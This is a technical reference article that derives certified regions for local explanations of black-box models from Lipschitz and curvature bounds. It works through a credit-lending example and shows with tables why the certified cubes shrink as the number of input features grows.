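# Certifying explanations of a black-box model from a Lipschitz bound, and why the certificates weaken in high dimensions

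## What it means to certify an explanation of a black-box model

Certifying an explanation of a machine-learning model means proving that the explanation stays accurate over a stated region of inputs, not only at the input it was computed for. Each explanation is local, meaning that it describes how the model behaves near a single input, usually as a set of weights showing how much each feature raises or lowers the output. The model is a black box, a function g that takes an input with d features and returns a number. The certifier can request the output at any input, with each request counting as one query, but cannot see the model's internal weights.

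*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) posed this problem and tested its methods partly on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications with 23 features. For a simpler example with two features, suppose a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay from an outside credit score and the average age of the applicant's accounts, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the applicant x = (0.6, 0.4), the model returns 0.68. A local linear explanation of that output is a weight vector α, say (0.8, 0.5), together with the linear function it defines, e_x(y) = 0.8y₁ + 0.5y₂, which also gives 0.68 at x. According to this explanation, the credit score counts for more than the age of the accounts, at least for similar applicants.

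Many explanations of this kind come from two methods, LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which queries the model on altered copies of the input and fits a linear function to the outputs. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the input and keeps only a few features so that a person can read the result. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes the difference between the model's output at x and its average output and divides it among the features according to their Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is its contribution averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Kernel SHAP, the black-box version, estimates these values by a weighted linear regression on queried outputs.

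### Fidelity, and where an explanation runs out

For another applicant, (0.7, 0.4), the same explanation gives 0.76. If the model returns 0.73, the explanation's infidelity at that input is the absolute difference, 0.03, and its fidelity is one minus that, 0.97. For (0.9, 0.4) the explanation gives 0.92, but if the model has levelled off and returns 0.75, the fidelity is 0.83. A user who wants to rely on the explanation picks a fidelity threshold θ, and the tolerance θ̄ = 1 − θ is the largest infidelity they will accept. With θ = 0.9, the explanation is good enough for the first of these applicants but not the second. Dhurandhar and colleagues mostly set θ at 0.75, which is loose when the output is a probability, because the explanation may give 0.70 where the model returns 0.45.

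Ribeiro and colleagues already asked that an explanation be locally faithful, meaning that it match the model near the input. Their method, LIME, minimises a weighted average of squared errors over sampled inputs. Even when this average is low, the error can be large at an input that was not sampled, and the weights decrease with distance without defining how far from the input the explanation should hold. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) define a local explanation as a region and a simple function meant to imitate the model on that region. By that definition, LIME supplies the function but leaves the region implicit. Shapley-based methods fit the definition less well because, as the paper points out, neither the region nor the local function is clear. Dhurandhar and colleagues obtain a local function by converting the SHAP values into an equivalent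 linear model, and certification supplies the region that both LIME and Shapley-based methods leave unspecified.

### The largest cube

The region that Dhurandhar and colleagues look for is a cube centred on x. A cube of half-width w holds every input whose features each differ from those of x by at most w. Their problem is to find the largest w such that

|g(y) − e_x(y)| ≤ θ̄ for every input y in the cube.

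A cube is a certified region once someone has proved that the condition holds throughout it, and it is violating if any input in it breaks the condition. The cubes are nested, so if one is violating, every larger one is too. In the lending example, the applicant at (0.9, 0.4) lies 0.3 from x in the first feature, which rules out every half-width of 0.3 or more. There may also be no certifiable cube at all. For one HELOC applicant, Dhurandhar and colleagues found that LIME's fidelity was below the threshold at x itself, so no cube around x could be certified. SHAP, which typically matches the model at x, did yield a region for the same applicant.

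A certified region lets a user apply one explanation to every input inside it instead of computing a new one each time. Its boundary marks where the explanation is no longer guaranteed to apply.

The demand for the *largest* cube matters because accuracy alone is easy to achieve. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that an explanation can score perfectly on a region containing only x while conveying nothing beyond the prediction, and that a region covering the whole input space would require the simple function to replace the model.

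### Why queries alone cannot settle it

A single query can refute a cube, as the applicant at (0.9, 0.4) did, but no finite number of queries can prove one if g may be any function. Suppose someone queries the lender's model on a grid of 10,000 applicants, spaced 0.01 apart in both features, and finds the infidelity within 0.1 at every grid point inside some cube. A second model could return the same outputs everywhere except in a disc of radius 0.005, centred midway between four neighbouring grid points in the cube, where its output dips by 0.3. The nearest grid points are about 0.007 from the disc's centre, so both models give the same 10,000 answers, even though the second must exceed the tolerance if the first stays within it throughout the cube.

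Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because two models that have given the same answers so far will get the same next query, and the dip can lie where none of the queries land. Random queries might hit the dip, but for any fixed budget, some dip is small enough that they will almost certainly miss it. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore aim only to certify approximately, with a high probability of being right, since a cube contains uncountably many inputs and they have only query access and a finite budget.

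Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg reach a related conclusion for an auditor with weaker access, who sees predictions and explanations only at randomly drawn inputs. They prove that such an auditor may need a very large number of inputs, because hardly any fall inside the regions when the regions are small. Their solution is to give the auditor more access to the model. For a certificate, one additional fact about g can be enough.

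### Lipschitz constants, and the distance they go with

The hidden dip does have to be steep. To fall by 0.3 within a distance of 0.005, the output must change at a rate of roughly 60 per unit of distance. If the certifier knew that this model never changes faster than 2 per unit, there could be no such dip. A Lipschitz constant states exactly this kind of limit. It is a number l such that, for all inputs x and y,

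|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ l × (distance from x to y).

With one feature, l is a limit on steepness. Suppose the model's only input is the share of their credit limit that an applicant has used. The output stays at 0.8 up to a share of 0.2, falls in a straight line to 0.5 at 0.4, and stays level after that. The steepest stretch drops 0.3 over a distance of 0.2, so the smallest valid l is 1.5, and any larger number is also valid. Given l, a single known output limits what the model can return for nearby inputs. If the model returns 0.65 at a share of 0.3, then with l = 1.5 it must return between 0.575 and 0.725 at 0.35. The true value is 0.575, the lower end of that interval. With l = 10, which is also valid, the interval would run from 0.15 to 1.15 and be nearly useless.

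A function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on neural networks built to have a known constant, points out that this excludes a classifier's final class label, which switches abruptly at the decision boundary. The Lipschitz constant is a property of the continuous score that determines the label.

With more than one feature, the Lipschitz constant depends on how we measure distance. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Largest-coordinate distance is the biggest difference in any single feature, so a cube of half-width w is exactly the set of inputs within largest-coordinate distance w of its centre. From (0.6, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.5), the Euclidean distance is about 0.141 and the largest-coordinate distance is 0.1. The function 0.8y₁ + 0.5y₂ rises by 0.13 over that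 step. Its smallest Lipschitz constant is about 0.94 for Euclidean distance and 1.3 for largest-coordinate distance.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives a general rule for differentiable functions in terms of the gradient, the vector of slopes in each feature. The constant is the gradient's maximum Euclidean length for Euclidean distance, and the maximum sum of its absolute slopes for largest-coordinate distance. Confusing the two can produce false certificates. For the function above, multiplying the Euclidean constant of 0.94 by a largest-coordinate distance of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.094, but the function can change by 0.13 over a step of that size.

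### Sound certificates and probabilistic ones

A certificate is sound if it is never wrong when its premises are true. Given a valid l, the weights α and the tolerance, an inequality yields a cube on which the explanation cannot fail. Ecertify, the search algorithm of Dhurandhar and colleagues, tests cubes by sampling, so its guarantee is probabilistic. If a cube breaks the threshold by at least some chosen margin, the chance that the algorithm certifies it anyway is at most p, which falls as the number of queries grows. The same distinction exists in research on adversarial robustness. Brau and colleagues class the certificates from networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound as deterministic, and those from randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, as only probabilistic.

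A sound method may fail to certify a cube on which the explanation is perfectly accurate, so the lack of a certificate is no evidence that the explanation fails there.

A certificate is also guaranteed to hold only when its premises are true. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a score called CLEVER, which estimates a Lipschitz constant near an input by sampling gradients and extrapolating to their likely maximum. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports the objection that such an estimate is only a statistical approximation and so has "a soundness problem". Using the estimate in an exact inequality does not fix this, because if the sampling missed the steepest part of the model, the certified cube could contain a violation even though the deduction was valid.

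### Robustness as the case of a constant explanation

Certifying that a prediction is robust, meaning that small changes to the input cannot alter it, is an older problem with a much larger literature. Dhurandhar and colleagues observe that it is a special case of certifying an explanation. Let the explanation be the constant function that returns g(x) at every input. The infidelity at y is then |g(y) − g(x)|, the change in the prediction, and a certified region is one where the prediction stays within the tolerance. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5, an applicant at 0.68 can lose 0.18 and still be approved. If the model has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, the score cannot fall by more than 0.18 within a distance of 0.12, so the approval holds throughout that neighbourhood. For classifiers with several classes, Brau and colleagues obtain the corresponding radius by dividing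 the gap between the top two scores, both available from a single run of the model, by the Lipschitz constant and by a factor of at most 2 that depends on the distance used.

Anchors, another popular method, uses constant explanations. It explains a prediction by a box of inputs on which the model's decision stays mostly the same, which amounts to a constant function and a region. A linear explanation leaves more to control, because both its output and the model's change as the input moves away from x.

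Dhurandhar and colleagues knew of no work in the robustness literature that certifies the original black-box model from queries alone. Randomized smoothing needs only queries, but it certifies a smoothed version of the model.

### What "without querying" means

Dhurandhar and colleagues write that when g has a known Lipschitz constant, a region can be certified "without querying". This applies only to the certification step, because the explainer has already queried the model to find the α being certified. According to them, LIME's default is 5,000 queries per explanation, and DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, a wrapper around LIME for tabular data, has the same default. How much that matters depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples in under three seconds on a laptop, but each explanation of an image network took them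 about ten minutes. Many users choose fewer samples. Dhurandhar and colleagues used 1,000 for their own tabular experiments and as few as 10 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

After that, computing the certificate takes some arithmetic and no further queries. The constant l typically comes from someone who can see the weights or who controlled the training. If the certifier had to estimate l by querying the model, certification would again require queries and would no longer be sound.

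Reusing explanations would bring the larger saving, but the evidence for it is mixed. On the HELOC dataset, Dhurandhar and colleagues report saving 80% of the queries LIME would have needed, by reusing explanations for other applicants covered by the regions Ecertify had certified. However, to count as covered, an applicant needed only the top 60% of features, as ranked by LIME, to fall within the region. Fidelity mostly held up under this looser rule. When they required 80% of the features, the regions covered almost no other applicants, which they attribute to the dataset having fewer than 7,000 training examples spread thinly over 23 features.

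## How a Lipschitz bound certifies a region by inequality alone

An explanation that matches the model at x has no error there. Away from x, the explanation's output changes at a rate that depends on the size of its weights, and the model's output changes at a rate of at most its Lipschitz constant l. The error can therefore grow no faster than the sum of these rates, so it stays within the tolerance for a small enough step from x. Dhurandhar and colleagues use this bound to derive a formula for the size of the step.

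### The derivation

Take any other input y. The linear explanation gives e_x(y) = αᵀy there, the weighted sum of the features. Dhurandhar and colleagues assume that the explanation is exact at x, so that e_x(x) = g(x), as in the lending example, where both are 0.68. Subtracting g(x) and adding e_x(x) then leaves the infidelity at y unchanged:

|g(y) − e_x(y)| = |g(y) − g(x) + e_x(x) − e_x(y)|.

The triangle inequality, by which the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, separates the model from the explanation:

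|g(y) − e_x(y)| ≤ |g(y) − g(x)| + |e_x(x) − e_x(y)|.

The first term on the right is the change in the model's output. The Lipschitz bound limits it to l‖y − x‖, where ‖y − x‖ is the Euclidean distance. The second term is the change in the explanation's output, |αᵀ(x − y)|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so this term is at most ‖α‖‖y − x‖, where ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Adding the two limits gives

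|g(y) − e_x(y)| ≤ (‖α‖ + l) ‖y − x‖,

and the right-hand side stays within the tolerance θ̄ as long as

‖y − x‖ ≤ θ̄ / (‖α‖ + l).

The inputs within that distance of x form a ball, and the explanation cannot fail anywhere in it. Dhurandhar and colleagues then take a cube inside the ball. The cube becomes narrower relative to the ball as the number of features grows.

For the lender's applicant at (0.6, 0.4), the weights (0.8, 0.5) have length 0.943. If the model's Lipschitz constant is 1.5 and the tolerance is 0.1, the radius is 0.1/(1.5 + 0.943), or about 0.041. Within that distance, the explanation's output can change by at most 0.039 and the model's by at most 0.061, which add up to the tolerance. The ball covers an applicant at (0.63, 0.42) but not the one at (0.7, 0.4), although the infidelity there was only 0.03.

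The derivation uses the Lipschitz bound only for pairs of inputs that include x. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) calls the smallest constant that works for these pairs the anchored Lipschitz constant. It is never larger than the ordinary constant and can be much smaller. The paper's example is tanh, an S-shaped curve common in neural networks. Its steepest slope is 1, so its ordinary Lipschitz constant is also 1. At x = 2, where the curve has nearly flattened, the anchored constant is below 0.582. If the explanation is the tangent at that point, with slope 0.071, and the tolerance is 0.1, using the anchored constant raises the certified radius from 0.093 to 0.153.

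### An explanation that is wrong at its own centre

LIME fits a whole neighbourhood and may miss the model's output at x. Dhurandhar and colleagues remark in a footnote that an error at the centre only shifts the bound. Working this out (the calculation is this reference's own) requires one extra term. If ε₀ = |g(x) − e_x(x)| is the infidelity at x, the same steps give

|g(y) − e_x(y)| ≤ ε₀ + (‖α‖ + l) ‖y − x‖,

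so the certified radius becomes (θ̄ − ε₀)/(‖α‖ + l). The error at the centre comes straight out of the tolerance. If ε₀ equals θ̄, the certificate covers x and nothing else. If ε₀ is larger, it covers nothing, which is correct because x itself violates the threshold.

For one HELOC applicant, Dhurandhar and colleagues report that LIME's fidelity was 0.87 against a threshold of 0.75. An error of 0.13 leaves 0.12 of the tolerance of 0.25, so on a Lipschitz model the radius would be less than half of what an exact explanation with the same weights would get. (Their HELOC model consists of boosted decision trees, whose output jumps, so the certificate would not apply to it.)

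The certifier can avoid this loss by adding the constant g(x) − e_x(x) to the explanation, which makes it exact at x and leaves the weights, the part a person reads, unchanged. This requires only the model's output at x, which the explainer has usually requested already. The correction always enlarges the certified region, because the error at x is the only error in the formula, but it does not always improve the explanation. LIME may be slightly wrong at x because that makes it more accurate further out, so removing the error at x can increase the error elsewhere.

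### A case with one feature

Dhurandhar and colleagues test their search on an artificial model whose correct answer they know. With one feature, its output near the origin is g(y) = y. The explanation is e(y) = 0.75y, the input to explain is x = 0, and the tolerance is 0.25.

The infidelity at y is |y − 0.75y| = 0.25|y|, which reaches the tolerance of 0.25 at a distance of 1, the true radius. The model's Lipschitz constant is 1 and the weight is 0.75, so the certified radius is only 0.25/(1 + 0.75) = 1/7, or about 0.143. At y = 1/7, the bound on the infidelity reaches 0.25, but the infidelity itself is about 0.036.

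The bound is loose because it relies on the triangle inequality. Moving one unit right from the origin raises the model's output by 1 and the explanation's by 0.75, so the difference between them changes by only 0.25. The triangle inequality adds the absolute values of the two changes instead, which gives a bound of 1.75.

The formula also underestimates the radius more as the explanation improves and the user becomes stricter. Dhurandhar and colleagues repeat the experiment with the slope and the fidelity threshold both at 0.5, and again with both at 0.9. The true radius is 1 each time, but the formula gives 1/3 in the first case and 1/19 in the second. Their sampling search found the true radius in all three versions, even with at most 10 queries per region tested, but it did not prove the result.

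### Why no larger ball follows from the same facts

No sound method that uses only l, α and the output at x can certify a larger ball, so a sharper derivation would not improve a certificate that is seven times too small. The argument for this is this reference's own, and Dhurandhar and colleagues do not give it.

Let u be the direction of steepest increase of the explanation, that is, α divided by its length. Consider the linear model

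g*(y) = g(x) − l uᵀ(y − x).

This model returns the right output at x and has Lipschitz constant l, so it is consistent with all the information available to the certifier. Its gradient points in the opposite direction to α. A step of length r in the direction u raises the explanation's output by ‖α‖r and lowers the model's output by lr, so the infidelity is (‖α‖ + l)r, which equals the bound. Any ball with a radius above θ̄/(‖α‖ + l) therefore contains an input at which this model violates the tolerance, so certifying that ball would be wrong for this model.

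In the lending example, g* is a model that lowers an applicant's score as their outside credit score and the age of their accounts go up. For an applicant 0.05 from x in the direction u, at about (0.642, 0.427), the explanation gives 0.727 and g* returns 0.605, so the infidelity is 0.122, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.1. LIME's samples would contradict g*, since they would show the output rising where g* has it fall, but the formula does not use those queries.

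Knowing that the output is a probability between 0 and 1 does not strengthen the certificate when the tolerance is below 0.5. Clipping g* to [0, 1] does not increase its Lipschitz constant, and the clipped function can always violate the tolerance on at least one side of x.

The argument concerns only balls, but the same facts also certify some inputs outside the ball. Given g(x) and l, the output at y can lie anywhere between g(x) − l‖y − x‖ and g(x) + l‖y − x‖. These two cone-shaped functions are the simplest case of the McShane–Whitney extensions, which *Lipschitz Extensions and Approximations* (2020) describes as the smallest and largest functions that have the given Lipschitz constant and pass through the known values. *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local Transfer* (2026) uses the gap between the two extensions to measure how tightly the known values constrain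 the unknown ones. With a single known value, the gap is 2l‖y − x‖, which grows linearly with distance from x.

The worst infidelity possible at y is therefore |αᵀ(y − x)| + l‖y − x‖, and an input is certifiable from these facts exactly when that sum is at most θ̄. Along α, the condition gives the same radius as the ball. At right angles to α, where the explanation's output does not change, it allows a distance of θ̄/l. For the lender, this distance is 0.067, compared with the ball's radius of 0.041, and it applies to applicants with a higher credit score and younger accounts in the proportion that keeps the explanation's output at 0.68. The full region is shaped like a flattened ball, thinnest along α.

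### Larger weights, smaller region

The formula uses the weights only through their length, so an accurate explanation and one with every sign reversed get the same radius. If the lender's weights are reversed to (−0.8, −0.5) and the explanation is shifted to give 0.68 at x, its certified radius is 0.041, the same as the original's.

The constant explanation, whose weights are all zero, always has the largest certified region among explanations that match the model at x. Its certified radius is θ̄/l, the same as that of a robustness certificate. The following comparison uses the model g(y) = y, with x = 0 and a tolerance of 0.25. The figures are this reference's own, except for the true radius for slope 0.75.

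| Slope of the explanation | Radius certified from l and α | True radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.143 | 1 |
| 1 (exact) | 0.125 | unlimited |

Ranking the explanations by certified radius exactly reverses their true order. The perfect explanation comes last because it has the largest weight, and the constant one comes first even though it describes the model worst.

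Using the model's gradient as the explanation limits the penalty. The gradient at x is never longer than l, so the certified radius is at least θ̄/(2l), half that of the constant explanation. Weights from LIME or SHAP have no such limit, and noisy weights longer than l would reduce the radius below that.

Dhurandhar and colleagues propose comparing explanation methods by the size of their certified regions. They mean the regions that Ecertify finds by querying the model, which depend on how accurate an explanation is. In their experiments LIME's regions were typically larger than SHAP's, but they warn against concluding that LIME is always more robust. For the HELOC applicant with a LIME fidelity of 0.87, LIME's region was larger, yet they judged SHAP's explanation more informative about that applicant. The query-free radius cannot support even this qualified comparison, because the only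 measure of accuracy it uses is the error at x.

The constant explanation also shows that a guarantee of fidelity does not make an explanation informative. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, discuss an "explanation" that consists of the prediction itself. It depends on the model, is specific to the input and is perfectly faithful, but it gives the user no new information. They call an explanation trivial if it rules out no possible functions for the model beyond those the prediction already rules out. The constant explanation is trivial by this definition, whatever the radius of its region.

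### Bounding the error instead of its two parts

The certificate weakens because it bounds the model and the explanation separately. A certifier with more knowledge can bound their difference, the residual g − e_x, directly. Suppose the residual has Lipschitz constant k. Its absolute value is ε₀ at x and grows by at most k per unit of distance, so the certified radius is

(θ̄ − ε₀) / k.

By the triangle inequality, the smallest valid k is never larger than ‖α‖ + l, and it can be far smaller. In the one-feature case, the residual is 0.25y, so k is 0.25 and the radius is 1, which is the true value. The residual bound exactly reproduces the last column of the table above.

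Plumb, Perer and colleagues had already argued in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) that how hard a model is to explain depends on the steepness of the difference between the model and its explanation. For example, a linear model with large coefficients has a large Lipschitz constant, yet a linear explanation describes it almost perfectly. Their method trains a model to keep this difference small by fitting a linear function to the model's outputs around each example and penalising the average squared error of the fit. They report improvements of at least about 25% in the fidelity and stability of the resulting explanations, and many exceed 50%. Ordinary penalties on the size of a network's weights had no such effect. An average over samples does not bound k, so a model trained this way still needs a separate bound before anyone can certify its explanations.

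Finding k requires access to the model's internals. It has a simple form when the model is continuous and made of linear pieces, as in a neural network with ReLU activations (units that pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero). Dhurandhar and colleagues note that, on a piece where the model's weights are β, the difference between model and explanation is linear, with weights β − α. The constant k over a ball is then the largest length of β − α among the pieces that the ball touches.

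Suppose the output near the lender's applicant rises with the credit score at a rate of 0.8 for scores up to 0.6, 0.5 for scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and 0.1 for scores above 0.7. It rises with the age of the accounts at a constant rate of 0.5. These rates reproduce the outputs of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.75 from the earlier example. The explanation's weights are (0.8, 0.5), so the residual's steepest slope is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.1/0.7, about 0.143. The true radius is 0.2, and the certificate from l = 1.5 and α alone gave a radius of 0.041.

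Differential verification offers a related technique for networks too large to go through piece by piece. It is usually used to prove that two neural networks, such as an original and a compressed copy, return nearly the same outputs over a region. *NeuroDiff* (2020) explains that analysing each network separately and then subtracting works badly because approximation errors accumulate in both networks before the subtraction. An earlier tool, ReluDiff, gets much more accurate results by bounding the difference between corresponding neurons layer by layer. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) also bounds the difference over a set of inputs, and if the bounds are smaller than a chosen ε, the two networks differ by less than ε throughout the set. With a linear explanation as the second network and θ̄ as ε, this would certify the explanation without a Lipschitz constant. However, a linear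 explanation has no hidden neurons to pair with the model's, so a method that relies on matching neurons would need adapting.

The better bound also takes more work to maintain. A single l works for every input and every explanation of the same model, but k depends on α, so someone with access to the model must recompute it for each explanation.

### What a bound on curvature adds

For a smooth model there is another useful fact, a limit M on how fast the gradient changes:

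‖∇g(y) − ∇g(z)‖ ≤ M ‖y − z‖ for all inputs y and z.

Suppose also that the explanation is the model's tangent at x, meaning that it is exact there and α is the gradient ∇g(x). On the way from x to an input at distance r, the model's slope starts out equal to the explanation's. After a distance s, the two slopes differ by at most Ms. Adding up these differences from 0 to r gives a total error of at most Mr²/2. Entesari and colleagues use the same quadratic bound, in one direction, to certify that a classifier's decision cannot change. Setting the error equal to the tolerance gives the certified radius

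√(2θ̄/M).

Neither the size of the weights nor l appears in it. With M = l = ‖α‖ = 1 and θ̄ = 0.25, the radius is √0.5, about 0.71, against 0.125 from the first formula. The function sin y at x = 0 fits these numbers, since neither its slope nor its curvature ever exceeds 1. Its tangent there is e(y) = y, and the true radius is about 1.17. (The comparison is this reference's own, as are the other figures for this function.)

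The curvature certificate's advantage grows as the tolerance shrinks, because cutting the tolerance to a quarter cuts the Lipschitz radius to a quarter but only halves the curvature radius. Entesari and colleagues prove for robustness that the curvature certificate is at least as large as the Lipschitz one when the curvature is small enough. The corresponding condition here is M ≤ 2(‖α‖ + l)²/θ̄. In the example, the Lipschitz certificate is larger only if M exceeds 32.

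LIME's weights are rarely equal to the gradient, but the argument survives a mismatch. If α differs from the gradient by a vector of length δ, the error is at most ε₀ + δr + Mr²/2, and solving for the radius gives

r = (√(δ² + 2M(θ̄ − ε₀)) − δ) / M,

which has the same form as the closed-form robustness radius of Entesari and colleagues. Explaining sin y with a slope of 0.75 instead of 1 makes δ equal to 0.25, and the certified radius falls from 0.71 to 0.5.

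That drop is misleading, because the flatter line actually stays within the tolerance up to a distance of about 1.66, further than the tangent does, by following the curve as it bends. Plumb and colleagues explain that a tangent depends only on the model and the point, so nobody can adjust it to suit a wider neighbourhood, while a fitted line can give up some accuracy at the centre to be more accurate further out. A curvature certificate still favours the tangent, so ranking two explanations by it can put them in the wrong order, as with the first certificate.

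*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives a bound on M for deep networks with differentiable activations. Adding this bound to the training objective lowers the curvature considerably, with little or no loss of performance. Entesari and colleagues extend such bounds to more general networks by combining bounds for individual layers. ReLU networks have no finite M unless they are linear throughout, because their gradient jumps from one linear piece to the next.

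Günther and colleagues give another reason for wanting to know M. They prove that if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, knowing its gradient at x does not reduce the complexity of the set of functions it might be. This is because changing any candidate function only within a tiny neighbourhood of x is enough to give it the required gradient. The gradient becomes informative when the possible models have limited slopes and curvature. A bound on M rules out these tiny alterations, so it helps make the explanation informative as well as certify the region where it holds.

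### Explanations that are not linear

The derivation of the first radius used only one property of the linear explanation, that its output changes by at most ‖α‖ per unit of distance. The same derivation therefore gives the radius (θ̄ − ε₀)/(L_e + l) for any explanation with a known Lipschitz constant L_e. One candidate is the neural decision tree, which has gradual transitions instead of hard splits. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) proposes it as a replacement for LIME's linear function and shows that it has a well-defined gradient and curvature everywhere. The maximum length of its gradient over a ball around x serves as L_e inside that ball.

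Ordinary decision trees and rule lists have no finite L_e, because their output is constant within each leaf or rule and jumps at the boundary. The Lipschitz inequality therefore cannot certify them, although Dhurandhar and colleagues allow both as explanations and Ecertify can test them by sampling.

It is still possible to certify part of the region without queries. Splitting the infidelity at g(x) gives

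|g(y) − e_x(y)| ≤ l‖y − x‖ + |g(x) − e_x(y)|,

and the certifier can compute the last term for any explanation, because its outputs are known everywhere. Suppose a one-split tree explains the lender's applicant by returning 0.68 for credit scores of at least 0.55 and 0.50 for lower ones. Above the split the last term is zero, so with l = 1.5 and a tolerance of 0.1 the certificate reaches 0.067 from x. Below the split the last term is 0.18, already over the tolerance, so the certified ball must stop short of the split, 0.05 away. If the lower leaf returned 0.66 instead, the term would be only 0.02, and the ball could continue past the split to a radius of 0.053.

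## How the certified cube shrinks as features are added

The certified radius θ̄/(‖α‖ + l) does not depend on the number of features, so a table with 23 columns and a photograph with 150,000 pixel values can have the same one. The cube inside the ball does depend on it. A corner of a cube of half-width w differs from the centre by w in all d features, so its Euclidean distance from the centre is w√d. The cube fits inside a ball of radius r exactly when its corners do, which gives a half-width of

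w = r / √d.

A corner of the cube is 1.4 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face when there are two features, and 10 times as far when there are 100. The lender's model has two features, so its radius of 0.041 gives a half-width of 0.029. If the model had 100 features but the same l and a weight vector of the same length, the half-width would be 0.004.

### The best cube from the same facts

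Dhurandhar and colleagues require only that the cube fit inside the ball. The same facts certify every point y where |αᵀ(y − x)| + l‖y − x‖ is at most θ̄, and a slightly larger cube fits inside that region.

Within a cube, both terms of the sum reach their maximum at the same corner, the one where each feature has moved by w in the direction of its weight's sign. The explanation's output changes there by w‖α‖₁, where ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The model's output can change by up to lw√d. Setting the total equal to the tolerance gives

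w = θ̄ / (l√d + ‖α‖₁).

These facts alone cannot certify a larger cube, because the model's output could fall by l per unit of Euclidean distance in every direction from x, and it would then reach the tolerance exactly at that corner.

For the lender, the half-width rises only from 0.0289 to 0.0292. The gain is larger when the explanation has few nonzero weights, as LIME explanations often do, because ‖α‖₁ is then close to ‖α‖ and can be far below its maximum of √d‖α‖. However, the term l√d remains, so the half-width always less than doubles when l equals ‖α‖. When all the weights have the same absolute value, the two cubes are identical.

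### A constant measured in the cube's own distance

The factor √d appears because l limits change per unit of Euclidean distance, while the cube is defined by largest-coordinate distance. Suppose the certifier instead has a Lipschitz constant l_∞ for largest-coordinate distance. No input in the cube is further than w from x by that measure, so the model's output changes by at most l_∞w. The explanation's output still changes by at most w‖α‖₁, and the certified half-width is

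w = θ̄ / (‖α‖₁ + l_∞).

The number of features no longer appears explicitly, although ‖α‖₁ and l_∞ may grow with it. The smallest valid constants for the two distances satisfy

l ≤ l_∞ ≤ l√d.

The constants l and l_∞ are equal for a model that uses a single feature. For a linear model that gives every feature the same weight, l_∞ is l√d. Someone who knows only l has to assume that l_∞ could be as large as l√d, and substituting l√d for l_∞ gives the previous formula. The Euclidean certificate therefore treats every model as if it might respond equally to all its features.

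### Three models compared

Three linear models show when this matters. For each, x is the origin, the tolerance is 0.25, and the explanation's weights are 0.75 times the model's, so the infidelity is a quarter of the model's output. The first model sums all the features, the second returns only the first feature, and the third averages the features.

| Model | True half-width | Cube inside the ball | Best cube from l | Cube from l_∞ |
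|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all features | 1/d | 1/(7d) | 1/(7d) | 1/(7d) |
| Single feature | 1 | 1/(7√d) | 1/(4√d + 3) | 1/7 |
| Average of all features | 1 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

For the sum, the certificate shrinks because the model gets steeper. Each added feature contributes another slope of 1, so with d features, moving every feature by w changes the output by dw. The true half-width shrinks at the same rate, so the certified half-width stays at one seventh of it. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested their search on an artificial model that matches this sum near the origin, with up to 10,000 features. With 10,000 features, the true half-width is 0.0001 and the certified one is about 0.000014. A better choice of distance would not help, because the explanation itself fails just outside a tiny cube.

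Adding unused features to the single-feature model doesn't change its slope, and its true half-width stays at 1, but the Euclidean certificate shrinks. With 100 features, the cube inside the ball has a half-width of 0.014 and the best cube obtainable from l has 0.023, while the largest-coordinate constant gives 0.143. The decline comes entirely from the mismatch between the two distances, because l = 1 also allows a model that responds a little to every feature.

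For the average, neither certificate shrinks as features are added. Each slope is 1/d, so the Euclidean constant is 1/√d and the certified ball has radius √d/7. The growth in radius exactly offsets the factor of √d lost in fitting the cube inside the ball.

The table uses the smallest valid constants. Suppose instead that the only known upper bound on the average's Euclidean constant is 1. With 100 features, this bound is valid but ten times too large, and using it reduces the best half-width from 0.143 to 0.023, the same as for the single feature.

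Loose constants are common for neural networks. Brau and colleagues explain that multiplying the layers' constants takes little compute but typically gives an overly pessimistic bound for the whole network. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) compared upper and lower bounds on the constants of trained networks of different depths. Beyond two layers, the upper bound grew roughly as the depth to the power 3.3 and the lower bound as the depth to the power 2.0, so doubling the depth widens the ratio between them about 2.5 times. A deeper network for larger inputs can therefore get a smaller certificate than a shallower one with the same true constant.

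### Half-widths for tables and images

Suppose l and ‖α‖ are both 1, every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the tolerance stays at 0.25. The Euclidean certificate then covers a ball of radius 0.125 for any number of features. The table below gives the cube inside that ball for the input sizes of four datasets that Dhurandhar and colleagues used. For the photographs, the input size includes three colour values per pixel, as in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023).

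| Input | Features | Certified half-width |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC credit applications | 23 | 0.026 |
| Arrhythmia, a medical table | 195 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour images | 3,072 | 0.0023 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 colour images | 150,528 | 0.0003 |

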